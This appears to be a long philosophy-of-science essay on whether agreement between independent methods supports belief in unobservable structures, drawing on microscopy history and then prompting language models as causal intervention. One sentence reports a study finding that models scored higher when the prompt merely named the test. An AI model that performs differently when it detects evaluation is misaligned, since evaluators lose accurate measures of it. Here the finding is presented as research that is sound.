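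### Different physics and independent errors

Hacking called the processes in his two microscopes "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". The philosophers Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that this is the wrong kind of independence, or at least not enough. They distinguish physical independence, which they call ontic, from conditional probabilistic independence. Methods are physically independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Two results E₁ and E₂ are probabilistically independent, in the sense that matters for a hypothesis H, if each supports H and

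P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H),

and the same equation holds when H is false. In other words, once we know whether the structure is real, learning what one instrument showed tells us nothing about what the other will show. When these conditions hold, the likelihood ratios multiply, as nine did with nine. The shared preparation breaks the equation for the case in which H is false, since 0.0804 is much larger than 0.1 × 0.1.

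Stegenga and Menon use a murder case to show that evidence can have one of the two kinds of independence without the other. Half the suspects live in La Jolla. A detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both from the murderer. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, compared with 40 per cent of the other suspects for each trait. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to a third. The hair and blood tests share no relevant physics, and neither test went wrong.

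They admit that the example is contrived, and nothing like it seems to threaten the dense bodies. A much more common problem is that the tests share an earlier step. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that the substance which turns harmless pneumococci into virulent ones is DNA, including its chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light and its response to enzymes. Critics pointed out that all six depended on the same purified sample. It might have contained up to 5 per cent protein without the chemical tests detecting it, and the protein might have been the active ingredient. The substance was DNA, but the critics were right that relying on a single sample weakened the evidence for it.

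Two methods can often share a theory without harm, because only their doubtful assumptions need to differ. Stegenga and Menon note that nothing is lost if both methods rely on wave optics, since hardly anyone thinks it is likely to be wrong in a way that would produce the same false result twice. This helps Hacking against critics who object that all microscopes depend on physics.

### Van Fraassen's two objections

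Kusch reports that in 1985 van Fraassen gave two replies to the argument from coincidence, one of which is that scientists may have adjusted the microscopes to agree. If they used one microscope as the standard for setting up the other, they produced the match themselves, and the second microscope doesn't provide independent evidence. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, cites a similar point by the philosopher William Bechtel, that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones.

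Calibration could not have produced the match that Hacking describes. A microscopist can adjust the magnification and focus and choose a stain, but these settings don't determine where the dots appear, and their arrangement differs from platelet to platelet. Choosing a stain because it gave a match would do little harm. If someone tried 100 stains and kept whichever happened to match the electron micrograph, the chance of an accidental match in the six-spot example would rise to about one in 12 million, and the stain would almost certainly fail to match on the next platelet. Skaer had also expected the pictures to differ.

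The objection is stronger against counts of dense bodies. Skaer and his colleagues used electron micrographs to show what mepacrine stains, so a laboratory that now counts dense bodies with mepacrine is relying partly, if indirectly, on the electron microscope. If its counts agree with those from electron micrographs, that is better evidence that the laboratory is competent than that dense bodies exist.

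Van Fraassen's other reply is that the two microscopes had the same input. If the same thing interacts with similar mechanisms, we should expect similar images, without assuming that either image faithfully depicts a structure in the specimen. The field emission microscope shows that similar images can recur without being faithful, since it repeatedly produces images of crosses and pairs of leaves from a nearly round molecule.

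If this reply is right, however, it answers most of what Skaer wanted to know about the dense bodies. If the dots match because the same slice went into both microscopes, then something about the slice determines where they appear, and they aren't artifacts of either microscope. The two microscopes also form their images by different mechanisms. A knife that squashed the slice would distort both images in the same way, but that would be an artifact of preparation. Without such an artifact, the dots could be misplaced in both images and still match only if the electrons and the dye shifted them by the same amount and in the same direction.

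Appealing to a shared input also causes a problem for van Fraassen. The slices on Skaer's grid had all gone through the same preparation, yet the dots formed a different pattern in each platelet. To explain why both microscopes show the same pattern in any one platelet but different patterns across platelets, we have to suppose that the slices differ from place to place in ways too small to see without an instrument. A shared input therefore explains the match only for someone who believes in unobservable differences. Van Fraassen can decline to explain the match, but then he has no rival explanation to offer.

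Kusch thinks both replies are correct, but notes that most readers, including Hacking, were not persuaded. The replies do show that a match between instruments can't by itself prove that an image is faithful. But neither reply gives a reason to doubt that the dots are in the slice. Nederbragt raised the more serious doubt about dense bodies, that something might have put them in the slice before it was viewed under either microscope.

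### Fifteen years of mesosomes

Bacteriologists met this problem with mesosomes, the bag-like folds of membrane that they saw inside bacteria. Nanninga (2023), one of the electron microscopists involved, recalls the episode in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*. George Chapman and James Hillier described "peripheral bodies" in 1953. Better methods of fixing bacteria with osmium tetroxide and slicing them thinly followed in 1958, and Philip Fitz-James named mesosomes in 1960. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga worked, thought they might be the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells.

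Fitz-James had the kind of evidence that Hacking recommends. According to Stegenga and Menon, he fixed the bacteria in several ways, saw mesosomes with both light and electron microscopes, and reported using a special stain to see them in living bacteria. Biochemists later purified and tested mesosomes, and researchers found them in several species.

Mesosomes also fit an influential theory. In 1963 François Jacob and two colleagues proposed that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, and that growth of the membrane pulls the two copies apart before the cell divides. Micrographs showed mesosomes touching the DNA. Antoinette Ryter used series of slices to develop a model in which the mesosome connects the DNA to the membrane and splits in two when the DNA has been copied.

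Around 1967 Nanninga began examining *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracture, which needs no chemical fixation. The microscopist freezes living cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal vapour, cleans the cell away and looks at the metal replica in an electron microscope. The freezing was gentle enough that yeast cells could keep growing after thawing. Nanninga found no mesosomes in bacteria frozen without fixation. When he fixed the bacteria with osmium tetroxide before freezing and fracturing them, mesosomes appeared.

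Nanninga intervened on the preparation by changing one step and keeping the rest, and the structure appeared or disappeared depending on that step. The fixed cells also showed that freeze-fracture could reveal mesosomes when they were present. Mesosomes might still have been real but so fragile that freezing destroyed them unless osmium had hardened them first.

At the time, microscopists disagreed about what a fractured membrane shows. The inventors of the technique thought the break ran along either surface of the membrane, whereas Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that it splits the membrane down the middle. Nanninga later found evidence for Branton's view, but his comparison between fixed and unfixed cells didn't depend on which view was right. He had fractured both kinds of cells in the same way, so he could attribute the difference between them to fixation while the dispute was still open.

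Few of Nanninga's colleagues accepted this at first. He recalls disbelief at conferences and "sometimes outspoken hostility", and he ended his 1971 paper with a milder warning than he thought the evidence justified. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir from the same laboratory, also recalls his scepticism and the missing mesosomes.

In 1976, Silva and colleagues published extensive experiments on how mesosomes vary with the fixative. *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson 2003) dates the retraction of the mesosome discovery to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Biologists now regard rapid freezing as the most reliable way to preserve fine structure, according to *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*, and attribute mesosomes to chemical fixation.

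Mesosomes still carry some information, because an artifact can depend on the condition of the specimen as well as on the chemicals used to fix it. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* describes growing *Bacillus subtilis* with and without diaphorin, which inhibits its growth. Mesosome-like structures were frequent in the treated cells and inconspicuous in the untreated cells. The researchers accept that fixatives create such structures, but take the difference as a sign that diaphorin had altered the membranes.

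### Rasmussen, Culp and Hudson

Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the case of mesosomes shows that agreement is a poor guide to whether a structure is real. According to Culp's summary in *Defending Robustness* (1994), for 15 years microscopists took micrographs from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes, then concluded that the preparations had produced them. Rasmussen also thought the researchers had reasoned in a circle, judging experiments by whether they gave the expected result.

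Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* that Rasmussen had read too little of the research. She argued that in the fuller literature, the more robust body of data did not support the mesosome, and that microscopists were justified in using agreement to conclude that it was an artifact. Hudson rejected this account too in *Mesosomes* (1999). He argued that microbiologists had relied on "reliable process reasoning", deciding which experimental process is most reliable and believing what it shows.

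Rasmussen's case shows that agreement between several methods is not enough. It counts less against the principle that agreement between methods with independent errors is evidence. Stegenga and Menon say that Fitz-James's methods shared a preparation technique, so the results resemble the third row of the table above. This diagnosis is a little too simple, because Fitz-James also reported mesosomes in living bacteria, which had not been chemically fixed. Stegenga and Menon also mention that some of the early evidence conflicted, and that Rasmussen thought researchers had explained the conflicts away as differences in experimental set-up. Even independent methods will seem to agree if researchers count only the results that match.

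Nanninga's experiment fits Hudson's account better than Culp's, because a single comparison gave a good reason to distrust many micrographs. In the earlier calculation, two positive results from a shared preparation raised the probability to 0.91, and one negative result from an equally good test with independent errors lowers it to about 0.53. But researchers also needed a reason to think freezing was more reliable than fixing, and part of that came from other evidence, such as the yeast that survived. Culp is right to that extent, and the ten years or so it took to persuade the field suggest that no single result was decisive.

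Hudson later defended his view in the book *Seeing Things*. Stegenga objects in a review that Hudson tells scientists to ignore every method except the best one. If one small randomised trial found that a drug lowers the risk of death, and ten large studies of a less reliable kind found that it raises the risk, a doctor should not disregard the ten. Less reliable methods also matter when results agree. If a hypothesis starts at even odds, a method with a likelihood ratio of nine raises its probability to 0.90, and adding a method with a ratio of only two raises it to about 0.95, provided that their errors are independent.

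### Whether agreement is worth seeking

In his 2026 paper, Hudson argues that agreement has no special value. He says that if a structure is real, whether an experiment detects it doesn't depend on whether an earlier one did, even if the two are almost identical. Scientists could therefore become as confident as possible by repeating one experiment with trivial changes, which is absurd.

The weakness of this argument is that if the structure isn't real, two nearly identical experiments are likely to produce the same error. They therefore fail the condition that Stegenga and Menon set for that case. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, had already answered an earlier version of the argument in much the same way. They say that if repeated runs really had independent errors, repeating them would be rational. Pollsters who want an average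 do this when they draw more random samples. Microscopists usually can't rely on repetition, because a fixative that produces a misleading image once will probably do so again.

Hudson recommends using different methods to find different properties of a thing, then asking whether the properties fit together. For example, a sweet taste, a white inside and a crunchy texture together suggest an apple. Much of the evidence for dense bodies is of this kind, from their chemistry to their absence in an inherited disease. But mesosomes also acquired a coherent set of properties: a place in the cell, a chemistry that biochemists could study and an apparent role in separating DNA. A shared mistake can produce a coherent set of properties as easily as it can produce matching pictures, so we still need to check for common sources of error.

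In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, forthcoming in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, Lehtinen defends agreement in a more limited form. The paper is mostly about mathematical models, but it also gives two rules for experiments. Researchers who obtain a result in an experiment that includes some component may become more confident that the component and the result go together, and they should become less confident of this if they obtain the same result without the component.

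Lehtinen's rules show why variety helps. Brian Bull saw dense bodies in unfixed platelets, which counted against the suspicion that a fixative had made them. By contrast, each micrograph of mesosomes in a fixed bacterium involved both a bacterium and a fixative, so by Lehtinen's first rule it strengthened the link between mesosomes and both. More micrographs could not separate the two possible sources until someone left out the fixative. Lehtinen claims only that agreement raises the probability of a result, not that it makes the result highly probable. Stegenga and Menon likewise think that evidence can raise the probability that a thing exists and still fall far short of justifying realism about it.

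### How much one has to know

Stegenga and Menon think experimenters can seldom be sure that their results are probabilistically independent, because they would have to know how the errors of both methods are related. Kuorikoski and Marchionni consider this requirement too demanding. Support comes in degrees, so researchers can gain something by ruling out some shared errors even if others remain. They also need to consider only the errors that could plausibly have produced the result. Scientists need oxygen to run any experiment, for example, but that shared condition is rarely a reason to distrust the results.

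Researchers can often learn about such errors without a full theory of the instrument. Kuorikoski and Marchionni's example is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Many scientists distrusted it while its physical basis was poorly understood. On this account, they were convinced when researchers electrically stimulated a macaque's brain and found a reliable connection between the stimulation and the resulting images, even though the theory still had gaps.

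How much one has to know also depends on the claim. Kuorikoski and Marchionni compare fMRI with magnetoencephalography, which detects the weak magnetic fields from currents in the brain. The two methods are fairly independent when used to find which area is active, but much less so when used to find what that area does, because both then rely on the same assumptions about how mental functions map onto places in the brain. Two language models trained on much of the same text may likewise agree for reasons unrelated to whether their output is true.

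The same distinction applies to dense bodies. To conclude that the dots are in the slice, a biologist needs to know that the two microscopes form images in different ways and that nobody has matched the pictures by hand. Hacking's critics are right that he relies on this little bit of physics, but it is far less than a theory of image formation. To conclude that the dots were in the living platelet, the biologist also needs practical knowledge of every step before the two methods diverged, and preferably an experiment that changes each one.

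Agreement is also often missing when scientists most need guidance. Stegenga (2009) gives the example of influenza. Clinical experience suggested that it spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane suggested that it travels through the air. Counting the methods on each side could not settle the question, because the methods were not equally good and there was no agreed way to weigh them. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that people who can't compare the reliability of conflicting methods should suspend judgement.

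Researchers can sometimes measure directly how far two methods share their errors. Suppose they take 1,000 specimens that they know lack a structure, prepare them as usual, and find that each instrument wrongly shows the structure in 100 of them. If the errors are independent, both instruments should be wrong on the same specimen roughly 10 times. If most of the risk comes from the preparation, as in the earlier example, this will happen about 80 times. Researchers can tell these results apart without optics, but they need some other way of knowing that the structure is absent.

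## Whether looking at an object of known structure proves the microscope right

The second disagreement is about what microscopists learn by looking at an object whose structure people designed. Platelets are natural, so Skaer could only compare one picture of them with another. But he used a metal grid that people had designed to find the same platelet twice, and Hacking based a separate argument on that grid.

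The argument answers van Fraassen's remark that the moons of Jupiter are observable because a traveller could go there and look. In *Microscopes*, Hacking proposes something less fanciful. Instead of flying to Jupiter, we can shrink a thing that we have already seen at full size:

1. Somebody draws a very large grid in pen and ink, with a letter in the corner of each square.
2. A photographer reduces the drawing to a tiny picture.
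3. A manufacturer deposits metal on the picture, which produces a disc barely visible to the naked eye.
4. A microscopist looks at the disc through almost any kind of microscope and sees the shapes and letters of the drawing.
5. Therefore the disc really is a tiny lettered grid, and the microscopes show it truly.

Hacking counts thirteen unrelated physical processes here, one that shrinks the grid and twelve that produce images of it. To doubt that the shrunken object is a grid, you would have to suppose that the first process turned the drawing into something else and that the other twelve all make it look like the original drawing. Hacking says this would take "a malign Cartesian demon of the microscope", after the evil spirit that Descartes imagined could deceive him about everything. But such a spirit would give us as much reason to doubt tables as grids, so it is no special reason to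 distrust microscopes.

Van Fraassen had replied to the argument from coincidence that two microscopes may agree because they have the same input. The grid adds to the argument because a shared input could explain why twelve microscopes give the same image of one disc, but not why that image also matches a drawing that anyone can inspect without a microscope.

### The charge of circularity

Van Fraassen replied in 1985 that Hacking's argument was circular. As Kusch explains the reply, we can know that the microscope image is true only if the photographic reduction preserved the structure of the drawing. But part of our evidence that it did is the image itself, which is good evidence only if it is true.

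Hacking's wording is open to this objection. He writes that he knows the image is true "because we made the grid to be just that way", and in the next sentence that he knows the manufacturing is reliable "because we can check the results with the microscope". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's slightly different version of the objection, saying that we made the grid that way already implies that we succeeded, which is the point in dispute.

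Van Fraassen also argued that Hacking was relying on an inference to the best explanation, although Hacking denied it. Van Fraassen thought the argument from many microscopes works only if we assume that "the persistent similarities in the relevant phenomena require, must have, a true explanation". A constructive empiricist rejects that assumption.

We can remove the circularity by restating the argument without assuming that the reduction worked. Somebody drew a grid and put it through steps meant to shrink it while preserving its shape. People then looked at the resulting disc through twelve kinds of microscope, and every image showed the letters of the drawing. A constructive empiricist can believe all of this, because drawings, factory procedures and images are observable.

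Hacking still has to infer from these facts that the tiny letters are on the disc. He does so by dismissing the alternative as incredible, which is effectively an inference to the best explanation. Van Fraassen's second charge is therefore stronger than his first. But the rival explanation of the grid, that the reduction spoiled the letters and every microscope happened to restore them, is specific enough to examine.

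### A check that could have failed

A check is viciously circular if it would have given the same result whether or not the thing being checked was sound. Suppose we have no idea whether to trust the reduction or the microscope, so we give each an even chance of being faithful, independently of the other. There are then four equally likely cases. If both are faithful, the image matches the drawing. If only one is, the letters come out wrong. If neither is, the image matches only when the second distortion happens to cancel the first, which we might expect once in a thousand times. After we see a match, the probability that both are faithful is

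0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.999.

We began with no confidence in either process, but a single result gives us good reason to trust both. Chalmers thought the work on dislocations supported both the theory of metals and the theory of the microscope in this way.

Suppose a laboratory shrinks the drawing with a lens, then enlarges the result by sending light back through the same lens in the same position. If the lens bends straight lines when shrinking the drawing, it straightens them when enlarging it, because the light retraces its path. The image will match the drawing whether or not the lens distorts, so if we thought there was an even chance that the lens was faithful before seeing the match, we should still think so afterward.

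Hacking's grid is much closer to the first case, but a light microscope and the camera that shrank the drawing both use glass lenses and might share a few faults. An electron microscope has no glass lenses. Hacking's appeal to unrelated processes therefore matters here too, because errors from unrelated processes are unlikely to cancel.

People can also use a known specimen to detect a false image. When Abbe's demonstration kit doubles the lines of a grating, anyone who knows the true number of lines can see that the image is wrong.

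### Below the limit of sight

Hacking's chapter describes only one reduction, to a disc near the limit of sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells the argument with a machine that makes the same grid in many sizes, some too small to see, and Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, imagines a similar series. People can check the first few reductions in such a series without a microscope.

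Suppose the strokes of a letter are 1 millimetre apart in the drawing, and each reduction halves the grid. After three reductions they are 0.125 millimetres apart. A person with normal sight can separate details about 0.07 millimetres apart, so they can still compare the grid with the drawing, and the microscope's image with what they see unaided. After the fourth reduction, the strokes are 0.0625 millimetres apart and blur together to the unaided eye. By then the reduction and the microscope have each passed three tests that didn't depend on the other, but we still have to ask whether they can be trusted at the fourth.

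Magnus takes his answer from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose essay *Real Realism* describes how Galileo won people over to the telescope. Galileo pointed it at distant buildings, which doubters could inspect up close. People then worried that it might fail in the heavens, though not in London or Amsterdam. So he also showed that people with ordinary eyesight could use it to see details, including some in the sky, that only the sharp-eyed could see unaided. And he argued that the heavens differed less from the Earth than people believed.

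Under Kitcher's general strategy, a method must give correct answers right up to the boundary of what we can check independently, and the reasons for thinking that the boundary affects its reliability must be mistaken. Magnus adds that we also need a positive reason to expect the method to work beyond the boundary. For a microscope, his reason is that it is the same object, used in the same way, whether someone is looking at the date on a penny or at a cell. People can then use the light microscope to check the electron microscope on details that both can show, and extend the method again.

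But using the same instrument isn't enough. A good light microscope that separates lines 300 nanometres apart will show only a blur if they are 150 nanometres apart, because Abbe's limit lies in between. We need to know whether anything that matters to the lens changes between the third grid and the fourth. Human sight fails at about 70,000 nanometres, which is more than a hundred wavelengths of green light, and there is no reason for a glass lens to behave differently just below that size. The lens reaches its limit at a much smaller size, and microscopists need either optical theory or finer known specimens to find it.

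Van Fraassen can still decline the fourth step. But the scepticism about induction that Norton finds behind his position would count equally against predictions about the next visible grid, which van Fraassen is willing to make.

The series supports belief in the fourth grid's letters, but it doesn't compel van Fraassen to believe in them, since he claims only that doubt is permissible. Someone who expects the fourth reduction to work like the third is taking an ordinary inductive risk, and the image of the fourth grid could have proved them wrong.

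Magnus does not accept Kitcher's larger conclusion that the same strategy lets us infer the truth of theories from their success. A microscope is a single object that people use repeatedly. Successful theories aren't physical objects, so we would need some other reason to think that what is true of one will be true of the next.

### Diatoms and ruled glass

People were testing optical instruments on familiar objects long before Hacking wrote about grids. In seventeenth-century Italy they often compared telescopes by looking through them at a page of print. *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy*, a 2026 conference paper, says that the physician C. R. Goring and the optician Andrew Pritchard borrowed the idea of test objects from astronomy in 1830, although Goring had described some for microscopes in 1827. Victorian microscopists used these tiny objects, whose intricate patterns are hard to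 see clearly, to judge their lenses, train beginners and entertain guests. Experts argued about how difficult each one was.

The first test objects were natural, such as hairs and insect scales, and later diatoms. According to *Test Objects*, a page on a site about antique microscopes, users assumed that the spacing of the markings was the same in every specimen of a kind, which was not quite true. A worse problem was that nobody had made these objects, so nobody knew what a perfect microscope would show. If one lens showed lines on a diatom and another showed a smooth surface, the first lens might be better, or it might be producing artifacts. Microscopists tested high-power lenses on the diatom *Amphipleura pellucida* in the 1870s, but in 1947 an electron microscopist was still proposing a possible structure for its shell.

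Friedrich Adolph Nobert, an instrument maker in Pomerania, made artificial test objects instead. From 1845 he used a diamond to rule parallel lines on glass, in bands of increasing fineness, by a method he kept secret. His first plates had ten bands, with lines about 2.3 micrometres apart in the coarsest and 0.56 in the finest. Later plates had nineteen or twenty bands. Antiques Trade Gazette's *Why a Nobert slide rules* says he worked "blindly", because his finest lines were about 0.1 micrometres apart. That is roughly half the smallest distance a good light microscope can resolve.

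A user who knew the spacing of the lines and the width of a band could calculate how many lines the band should contain. In the 1860s two Americans, Stodder and Greenleaf, reported seeing lines in the nineteenth band, although Stodder thought it impossible to count them. A critic had also seen lines there with several lenses and believed they were real, but concluded they were spurious after counting them and having them photographed. The critic hoped Stodder and Greenleaf would try counting theirs. According to Luminous-Lint, a website on the history of photography, J. J. Woodward of the US Army Medical Museum was the first to resolve the nineteenth band, in 1869.

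Abbe did not publish his theory until 1873, so none of these microscopists had a correct account of how their images formed. They could still tell that some of the lines they saw were false, because they knew how many there should be. They also came close to the limit of the light microscope before anyone could explain that limit.

Nobert's customers were partly in the position van Fraassen describes, since they judged lenses by the lines and could check the lines only with lenses. One American writer admitted assuming that the lines were where Nobert said, because nobody had yet found a mistake on his plates. The botanists Nägeli and Schwendener argued that no machine could rule completely identical bands, but the anatomist Max Schultze thought three of the plates were remarkably alike. Anyone who trusted the finest bands was inferring that because the machine had ruled the coarser ones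 correctly, it had also ruled lines that nobody could see.

That inference turned out to be right. According to the Antiques Trade Gazette, Nobert had ruled the finest lines, but microscopes could not resolve them until 1966. That is probably just when someone checked, since Menter had photographed much finer detail ten years earlier.

A natural object can also become a standard once people know enough about it. *Test objects and other epistemic things* (Mody and Lynch, 2009) traces the history of the silicon (111) 7×7, a repeating arrangement of atoms on the surface of a silicon crystal. Physicists puzzled over it for years and proposed many rival models. In 1983 Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer published images of it from their scanning tunnelling microscope. The pattern's regularity makes it useful for testing instruments and training novices.

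Electron diffraction had already shown how often the pattern repeats, so physicists could use the pattern to support their trust in the new microscope without reasoning in a circle. The microscope also showed that the samples were probably much less orderly than physicists had believed, which diffraction had missed.

### From ruled lines to soft tissue

Abbe worked out his theory for diatoms and ruled gratings, and inferred that it also applied to specimens with no regular pattern. Gage objected that ordinary microscopy is different. This did not refute the theory, but it is a fair reason to be cautious about test objects, since a lens that does well on ruled lines may do less well on a piece of liver.

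One reason is that users could adjust the microscope to suit the lines. Schultze got as far as the fifteenth band by sending the light in at a slant. This helps to separate lines that run across the direction of the slant, but not lines parallel to it, and the structures in tissue run in all directions. Another reason is that the best lens for fine lines has a wide aperture, which keeps only a thin layer of the specimen in focus. That is no problem for scratches on flat glass, but it makes a fibre hard to follow through a thick slice. In the 1850s, William Carpenter was already reminding microscopists in his popular handbook that a good lens has to do more than resolve test objects.

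The same limit applies to Hacking's grid. In Skaer's pictures, the known letters and the unknown dots appeared side by side. If the letters were in the right places, neither microscope had stretched or rearranged the picture at that scale. But the dots were much smaller than the letters and made of different material, so the letters were a weaker test of whether the microscopes showed the dots correctly. The letters also did not test what had happened to the platelets before Skaer put them on the grid.

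A test on a known specimen therefore carries over best when the unknown specimen is like it in every way that could cause an error. Researchers face the same problem when they test a method on language models built with known mechanisms. In biology, the ideal known specimen would be soft and irregular, and would be fixed, sliced and stained like the tissue, but people can't make a cell to a known design as they can a grid. A microscope could have shown every letter on a metal grid correctly and still shown mesosomes in the bacteria lying on it, because fixing the bacteria produced the mesosomes, and the grid did not test that step.

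## Prompting a language model as intervention

Hacking's microscopist learns about a cell by changing it and watching the result. People who study language models most often change the input text. A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic, which engineers have tuned by training the model on an enormous amount of writing. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that we could in principle write all this as one function. Its output is a probability for every token that could come next. A separate step picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The text a person supplies is the prompt, and prompting means changing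 it and recording what the model outputs.

A language model can be either the specimen or the instrument in Hacking's laboratory. It is the specimen when researchers study how it works, using prompts and interpretability methods, which are ways of looking for the internal parts that represent or compute something. If a doctor asks a model what is wrong with a patient, the model is the instrument and the patient is the specimen.

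| | Model as specimen | Model as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| What people want to know about | The model | The world |
| Retraining the model | Altering the specimen | Adjusting the microscope |
| Counterpart of microinjection | Changing a chosen fact in the prompt, or a part inside the model | Changing a known fact in the world or the input, to see whether the answer follows |
| An answer that changes because of a typing error | A finding about the model | An artifact |

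### Card games with aliens

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) treat the model as an object of study and argue that prompting is a science of behaviour. They say that playing card games with an intelligent alien species would teach us things that would be hard to learn by dissection. They distinguish prompt engineering, which searches for the wording that gets the best result, from prompt science, which varies prompts to find and test regularities. Claims in prompt science can be tested and found false. For instance, anyone can check whether adding "let's think step by step" to a maths problem makes a model more accurate. It did, and the discovery led to models trained to reason in writing before they answer.

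Prompting can also reveal something about how a model works. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Holtzman and Tan cite experiments in which a model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. A model that had learned a general rule for shifting letters should have performed about equally well on all of them.

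Holtzman and Tan describe prompting and interpretability as causal interventions at different levels. An interpretability researcher changes the model's internals, for example by removing a part, while a prompter changes the input text. They think prompting is better for finding out what a model can do and why it might have learned to do it, and interpretability is better for explaining how the model does it internally. Prompting also works on models of any size.

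The philosopher James Woodward's account of causes supports calling prompting an intervention. As Millière and Buckner explain it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. A researcher who changes one fact in a prompt and gets a different answer has intervened in this sense. But prompting is more like changing the liquid around a cell than injecting a chosen part of it, because the researcher can't choose which numbers inside the model will change.

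Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Researchers who analysed a small model trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle. Others later found models that do such sums by a different procedure. Nobody could have worked out which procedure a model used from its correct answers alone. Millière and Buckner conclude that serious research on what models can do has to examine more than their behaviour.

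*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models scored significantly higher when the prompt merely named the test that the questions came from. Holtzman and Tan's further claim that models, unlike people, are free of observer effects is therefore too simple.

### Asking is not interfering

A model's explanation of how it reached its answer is another output, produced in the same way as the answer. Someone who reads it hasn't changed anything whose effect they could check, so they are more like Hacking's observer at the peephole than his biologist with the needle.

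An experiment in *Context or Knowledge* (2026) shows what intervention adds. Four models answered a question from a document containing a false fact, then named the document as their source when asked. They might have inferred this by comparing the answer with the document in front of them. To test that, the researchers deleted the document or replaced it with an irrelevant fact after the model had answered, and only then asked about the source. The models' reports never changed. They also stayed the same when a model had answered from memory and the researchers then inserted a document that agreed with the answer. In both cases the reports still matched how the answer had been produced, so they were better than a sceptic might expect. But the researchers could rule out the comparison only by changing the document, which also altered the model's internal record of the text.

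### Two prompts that differ in one fact

Suppose someone claims that a model uses a patient's allergies when it recommends an antibiotic. To test this, they could describe a man with a chest infection and ask the model to choose between amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and doxycycline, which isn't. The man is allergic to penicillin in one version and to latex in the other, and nothing else differs. They write the case in 50 wordings and run both versions of each wording many times, since the model picks its tokens partly at random.

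Suppose the model recommends amoxicillin in 85 per cent of the latex runs and 3 per cent of the penicillin runs, and the share is lower with penicillin in all 50 wordings. If the allergy made no difference, each wording would be equally likely to shift either way, and all 50 would shift downwards only about once in a million billion (2⁵⁰) tries. This result would therefore be very good evidence that the recommendation depends on the allergy. If the share fell in 27 wordings and rose in 23, the experiment would count against the claim. A large fall would also count against it if changing a few unimportant words had just as large an effect.

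The 50 wordings aren't fully independent, since they all contain the word "penicillin", much as slices from one preparation share a fixative. The researcher could add a version that instead says the man once came out in hives after taking flucloxacillin, which is also a penicillin. If the model still avoids amoxicillin, it isn't just reacting to that word.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why the unimportant changes are essential. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed the answer of the model DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9 per cent of cases, while rewording a single sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1 per cent of the answers. The difference is about seven questions, well within what chance would produce. Swapping the gender also changes words, and the reworded version shows how much the words alone might matter. Without that comparison,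 the first result would look like evidence that gender sways one diagnosis in seven.

Yang and colleagues then tested their method on cases where they knew the right result, as a microscopist uses a known specimen. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed 87 per cent of the time in a smaller model and 96 per cent in a larger one, far more than after rewording. They also made the patient a year older, which shouldn't affect the answer, and found almost no effect. They recommend that the harmless rewording change about as many words as the edit under test. In one task, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent as they reworded more of the prompt.

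Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one. In another experiment, models classified people as professors or nurses from short biographies. Swapping the person's gender, in either direction, changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But changing a man to a woman cut the odds of "professor" by about 40 per cent. The odds were usually so lopsided that the model gave the same answer anyway. Someone who recorded only the answers could easily have concluded that gender had no practical effect.

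### Typing errors and scoring errors

Researchers had known for some years that trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's output. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that changing capital letters, spaces or separators could greatly change a model's test scores. Holtzman and Tan welcome this brittleness because it helps them discover what a model responds to, but it is a defect for someone who wants to use the model as an instrument.

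Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring was largely to blame. In many tests, the scoring program either takes the permitted answer that the model gives the highest probability or searches the output for exact wording. It can therefore mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected.

Researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 versions of the instructions. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point, so most of the variation in the science scores came from the original scoring method. In mathematics, where the scoring program could already recognise different ways of writing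 the same expression, the results were steady with either method.

Individual answers can change even when the average stays steady, which matters to a doctor who asks only one question. Human markers looked at a sample of questions from each set and found that, for 27 per cent of them, at least one of the 12 versions changed whether the answer was right. For the hardest science questions, the figure was 48 per cent.

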